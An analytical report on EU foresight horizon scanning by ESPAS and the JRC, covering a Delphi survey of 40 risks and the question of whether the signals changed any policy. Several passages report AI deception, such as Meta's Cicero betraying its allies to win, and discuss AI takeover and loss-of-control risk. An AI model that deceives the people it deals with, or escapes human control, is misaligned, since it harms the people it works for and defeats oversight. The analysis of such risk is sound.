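Issues 1, 3 to 8 and 10 contain no signal about people losing control of AI systems or about the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. None of the workshop cards in ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning Signal Cards* deals with these subjects either. The cards cover issues up to the eighth, including some signals from Issue 2, such as "Silent citizenship". The full texts of Issues 2, 9 and 11 were not checked, so one of their lower-ranked signals may deal with these subjects, though the titles of the top three signals in each issue don't suggest them.

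The closest entry is "AI trained for human shortcomings" in Issue 7, where ESPAS writes that some AI systems are learning to lie. Its example is Cicero, a system that Meta trained to play strategy games and that betrays its allies when this helps it win. The four-sentence entry treats lying as one of several human-like errors. But a betrayal that wins the game is not an error if the system's goal is to win, which is why deception worries people who work on AI safety. Successful deception may become more common as a system improves, whereas errors usually become rarer.

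The autonomous agents in the scans are mostly robots, vehicles and drones. "Human-swarm teaming" in Issue 4 comes closest to addressing how to control them. ESPAS describes people planning the mission while an AI agent plans and carries out the individual tasks, much as a shepherd works with a sheepdog. ESPAS considers swarms under human control the most reliable and ethically responsible kind. Software agents get less attention. In Issue 10, ESPAS does not discuss what happens if an agent with its own data savings account spends or sells something against its owner's wishes.

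The think tank ICFG has made a related criticism of another ESPAS publication, the 2024 Global Trends Report, saying that it underestimates the transformative impact of AI. The scans have a narrower gap, in that ESPAS has written about AI as a lover, priest, colleague and moral adviser, but hardly at all about AI that does not follow instructions. Officials who use the cards in a workshop will see even less about this, because the deck leaves out both "AI trained for human shortcomings" and "Artificial moral agents".

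## Where did the results go, and did they change anything?

The best-documented use of the signals is the Joint Research Centre's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), a pilot study in which the EU Policy Lab worked out how 20 weak signals might lead to 40 risks for the EU. Signals also went into a report for the EU's incoming leaders, a deck of workshop cards and sessions for Commission staff. It is much harder to find a policy that changed because of a signal.

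### From 20 signals to 40 risks

The risk study started with ten "snapshots of the future", short newspaper articles from imaginary worlds. Workshop participants built each world from two signals chosen at random. One snapshot combines modular factories with internet crashes, and another combines fuel made from sunlight with devices for communicating with animals. The JRC admits that the logic is sometimes strained, but it wanted people to deal with a future they had not planned for, as they would in a crisis.

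In workshops with more than 60 participants, groups used futures wheels to trace each change through two knock-on effects to a risk or an opportunity. The JRC sorted the results into 44 potential developments and 40 risks, and grouped the risks into ten clusters.

The signal "Radical transparency", for example, describes growing calls for organisations to publish nearly everything, including contracts and salaries. If governments did this, closer public scrutiny might expose more scandals and make people lose trust in political institutions, so loss of trust became one of the 40 risks. Muench, Asikainen and colleagues (2026) use the same signal in *Explore the futures*, a JRC workshop guide, to show that closer scrutiny could also increase trust. They also point out that a different group can get different results from the same wheel. Another 60 people might therefore have come up with quite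 a different list of risks.

None of the 20 signals is mainly about AI. The digital ones cover things such as the metaverse, internet failures and publicly run digital infrastructure. AI appeared only later, in the title of one snapshot and in the discussion of the risks.

### How 92 people rated the risks

The JRC then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Of the 92 people who took part, 68 answered every question. Almost half (45%) worked in the public sector and 28% in academia, and 62% had dealt with risks for at least five years.

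Respondents rated the scope and severity of each risk on scales from a 2013 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Scope has five levels:

- personal: one person, as in a fatal car crash
- local: one region or distinct group, as in a genocide
- global: all or much of humanity, as with the thinning of the ozone layer
- trans-generational: several generations, as with population ageing
- pan-generational: all or almost all generations, as with the destruction of cultural heritage

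Risks have three levels of severity: imperceptible (like the loss of one species of beetle), endurable (like a dark age), and crushing (like a deadly and painful plague).

The JRC took the most common answer on each scale and combined the two. A risk counted as globally catastrophic if its scope was at least global and its severity at least endurable, and as existential only if its scope was pan-generational and its severity crushing. The JRC classified 29 risks as globally catastrophic and three as existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans". The other eight were less serious.

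The threshold for a global catastrophe was low enough that cybercrime, slow technological innovation and price-fixing by cartels all met it. Authoritarianism did not, because the largest group of respondents (43%) thought that it would affect people only at the personal level. The ranking is not much use for setting priorities because it puts price-fixing above authoritarianism.

The survey also left out how likely each risk was and when it might occur. The JRC argues that governments need to prepare for very serious risks whatever their probability. That is a fair reason to put a risk on a checklist, but an official with a limited budget still has to decide which risk to deal with first. The EU Policy Lab's news article about the study, *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), overstates the study by saying it evaluates the "gravity and urgency" of the risks, since urgency depends on timing.

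### What does "loss of power by humans" mean?

The existential rating for "loss of power by humans", which looks like the study's most important result for AI, is weaker than it seems. On scope, 53% of respondents chose pan-generational, and on severity, 50% chose crushing, but these need not be the same people. The share who chose both could be anywhere from 3% to 50%.

The table gives the same calculation for the other two existential risks and for poverty. It assumes that the same people answered both questions.

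| Risk | Pan-generational | Crushing | Could have chosen both | JRC rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental degradation | 68% | 80% | 48–68% | existential |
| Loss of power by humans | 53% | 50% | 3–50% | existential |
| Environmental disasters | 25% | 79% | 4–25% | existential |
| Poverty | 23% | 49% | 0–23% | globally catastrophic |

At most half of the respondents rated loss of power as existential, and the minimum in a survey of this size would be two or three people. If the two answers were independent, the share would be about 27%. The real figure is probably higher, because someone who chooses the top of one scale is more likely to choose the top of the other. The number of people who chose both would settle the matter, but the JRC gives only separate results for each scale.

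Environmental degradation is the only one of the three with a fairly secure rating. Environmental disasters should not be on the list under the JRC's rule, because the most common answer on scope was trans-generational (48%). Poverty had almost the same result on scope (49% trans-generational), and "crushing" was also the most common answer on severity. Unless the published percentages are wrong, the two risks belong in the same category.

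A bigger problem is that it's unclear what respondents thought they were rating. Loss of power belongs to a cluster called "end of dominance of humans", which mixes AI with legal rights for animals and ecosystems. The Joint Research Centre introduces the cluster by mentioning AI that surpasses human abilities and a possible loss of control. But when it explains how the risks could come about, humans lose power because animals gain rights and political representation, while AI leads to biased decisions. The conclusions again present loss of power as a possible downside of protecting nature.

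Respondents' comments suggest they had both ideas in mind. They argued that people could deactivate the machines, and that humans write the laws on nature and animal rights and so could limit any harm. The first argument assumes that switching the machines off would still work, which people who worry about loss of control doubt. Respondents also said it was difficult to rate the risks without more context. Some may have pictured an AI takeover and others a parliament with seats for rivers, and there is no way to separate their answers. The survey therefore can't support the claim that European experts consider AI an existential threat.

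The EU Policy Lab's article made the meaning even less clear by calling the risk "loss of human autonomy", which sounds more like people depending too much on technology than losing control of the world.

The article also promised policymakers an "engagement tool" for exploring risks in their own fields, due in autumn 2024. The 2026 workshop guide appears to be that tool, or its successor. It starts from ESPAS signals, includes an optional step for identifying risks, and describes sessions of one to three hours that people can run without experience as facilitators. But the guide spreads the method more than the findings, since a department could follow all of it without looking at any of the 40 risks.

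### Circulated, cited or acted on?

Organisers circulate a signal when they present it or make it available to people. A publication cites a signal when it uses it and shows where it came from. Officials act on a signal when they change a law, budget, programme or plan at least partly because of it.

| Route | Circulated | Cited | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risks on the Horizon* | yes | yes | not established |
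| Global Trends Report | yes | yes | not established |
| Signal Cards | yes | not established | not established |
| Sessions for Commission staff | yes | not established | not established |
| Scans for the European Innovation Council | yes | yes, in the project's own report | not established |
| Commission and member-state foresight networks | not established | not established | not established |
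| Annual Strategic Foresight Reports | not established | not established | not established |

An effect described as "not established" may still have happened. Officials rarely write down where an idea came from, and a conversation at a workshop could affect a policy years later without any record of it.

### The Global Trends Report and its critics

The report with the most prominent readers is *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), which ESPAS published in April 2024 for the leaders who would take over after that year's European elections. Each of its ten chapters on trends has a box called "On the horizon" with an example from the scanning. Two of the boxes are about AI: "AI generated worlds" in the technology chapter and "digital co-workers" in the chapter on life and work. "Radical transparency" also has a box, as do two other signals from the risk study, on population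 decline and longevity.

The boxes clearly show that the results were cited, but they seem to illustrate the argument more than contribute to it. The final chapter sets out strategic choices for EU leaders, and its pages on technology cover regulation, research funding and skills without returning to virtual worlds or AI colleagues. Noonan and colleagues also avoid recommending particular policies, so even a reader who agreed with every page would not know what to do about a signal.

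The main criticism of the report's treatment of AI comes from *Future-Proofing Europe*, an analysis by ICFG, the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. *Future-Proofing Europe* argues that the report underestimates AI when it expects that generative AI "towards 2040 could be a peer in human collaboration". ICFG says AI might reach that level well before 2040, depending on what "peer" means. It adds that generative AI is only one part of general-purpose AI, and that it already saw early signs of long-term planning and autonomous decision-making.

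The first reason has held up well. By the end of 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI has also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

The statement that AI "could be a peer towards 2040" was a poor guide for planning. A leader who relied on it in 2024 would have expected more than a decade to prepare for something that has already happened in some fields. The statement is not strictly false, because AI is not yet a peer in all kinds of work. Even the best agents still fail at many of the freelance projects that human professionals complete.

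In the report, Noonan and colleagues were less cautious about the worst outcomes. They name AI "taking over" and causing real catastrophes as an extreme risk, and write that generative AI could be the biggest disruptor since the founding of the EU. ICFG quotes both points with approval. However, the takeover risk gets a single sentence, with no explanation of how it might happen. The chapter's discussion of what technology could mean for the EU covers research spending, venture capital and technical standards. The idea of a takeover probably didn't come from the scanners, since they have published hardly anything about loss of control.

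### Cards and sessions for officials

The Signal Cards brought the signals to people who would not read a newsletter. The EU Policy Lab's *A new tool to set the mood for the future* (July 2025) introduced them as icebreakers, after the Lab had found that signals worked well for starting conversations in workshops. Anyone can use the 113 cards under a Creative Commons licence.

Each card describes one signal and asks a question, such as what would happen if someone pushed it to an extreme. ESPAS suggests four exercises of 15 to 30 minutes. In one of them, everybody picks a card that makes them curious, and pairs discuss how their two signals together could affect the workshop's topic. A longer exercise of two to three hours ends with questions such as what people should do now. These questions are the closest the cards come to policy, but whoever ran the workshop keeps the answers. ESPAS asks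 users for feedback by email and does not say how many people have used the deck.

Commission staff can also hear about signals in quarterly sessions called Futures Insights. ESPAS planned four of these for 2025, each an hour long. They end with a short talk by a guest who collects signals at another organisation, such as the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. An hour every three months is enough to make people aware of a few signals, but probably not to work out what they mean for a particular law. The programme gives no attendance figures.

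### Technology scans for the European Innovation Council

The European Innovation Council (EIC), the EU's main programme for finding and scaling up new technologies, may be the shortest route from a signal to public money. In the ANTICIPINNOV project, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) scanned individual fields for the EIC, including space systems, quantum technologies, food, and solar fuels. The JRC and the EIC continued this work in FUTURINNOV, and *Powering the Future* followed in May 2026.

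Unlike in the ESPAS exercise, specialists in these scans look at their own fields. Eurice's *Everybody Is Looking into the Future* describes a workshop on food and agriculture in January 2024, to which the EIC invited one of the company's food technology experts. Participants analysed signals from early research and looked for opportunities to invest in emerging technologies. The EIC has an obvious way to act on these signals, which is to fund the people developing the technology, whereas a signal like "AI in love and religion" has no such obvious next step.

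The EIC was still trying to improve the process in 2026. For a session at its annual summit, with a speaker from the EU Policy Lab, it asked how people could detect technology signals earlier and who else should be involved. This suggests that the EIC takes the scans seriously but is not fully satisfied with them. Showing that the scans changed anything would require a funding call or investment that the EIC explained by citing a signal.

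### Foresight networks and annual reports

The 2025 scanning programme has no session for either the Commission's Strategic Foresight Network, which connects its departments, or the separate EU-wide network of ministers and senior officials from the member states. Both seem like natural places to discuss signals, because their members are closer to decisions than most scanners are. Individual members may read the newsletters or attend other events, so signals could still spread through the networks, but the programme doesn't document this.

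The Commission's annual Strategic Foresight Reports have a clearer connection to the JRC, which wrote supporting studies for three of them. The JRC's foresight work therefore reaches the top of the Commission, but these studies were separate projects and are not evidence that the signals reach it too.

The 2025 report also shows why similar themes are weak evidence of influence. According to Creatives Unite's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), the report emphasises AI's "enormous transformative power" and calls for AI that is ethical, safe and human-centric. The scanners have written about AI and ethics too, but the topic was common in Brussels by then. A shared idea that was unusual would be better evidence. If a Commission report proposed managing personal data through social security, for example, the scanning would be a likely source.

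### What the organisers say about influence

The organisers make much stronger claims than these documents support. The EU Policy Lab wrote in January 2024 that the results of horizon scanning "play an important role in shaping forward-looking EU policies". It called them particularly vital for forward planning and agenda setting, and said the exercise had proven effective since the 2022 pilot. The article names no policy, plan or agenda that the results shaped. Its figures, such as the number of scanners and signals, measure how much the network produced.

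Stephen Quest, the chair of ESPAS, makes the more modest claim in the foreword to the Global Trends Report that ESPAS has had a "clear 'nudge' effect" by encouraging the EU institutions to develop their own foresight capacity. This is more plausible, because the institutions now have more foresight staff, networks and publications than when ESPAS began. But the claim is about how institutions organise themselves, and it covers more than a decade of work, most of it before the scanning started.

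ICFG offers some outside support, saying that earlier Global Trends Reports anticipated major shifts in EU policy and that the 2019 edition highlighted climate change before the Commission made the Green Deal its priority. The report may have influenced the Commission, but a simpler explanation fits the timing just as well. Climate change was already a major political issue in 2019, and people working on the report and on the Green Deal could see the same protests and election results.

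ESPAS could test its influence fairly easily. Six months after a workshop, it could ask participants whether a signal had led them to change anything in their work and, if so, which document shows the change. Even a few specific answers would be more convincing than a general statement about shaping policy.
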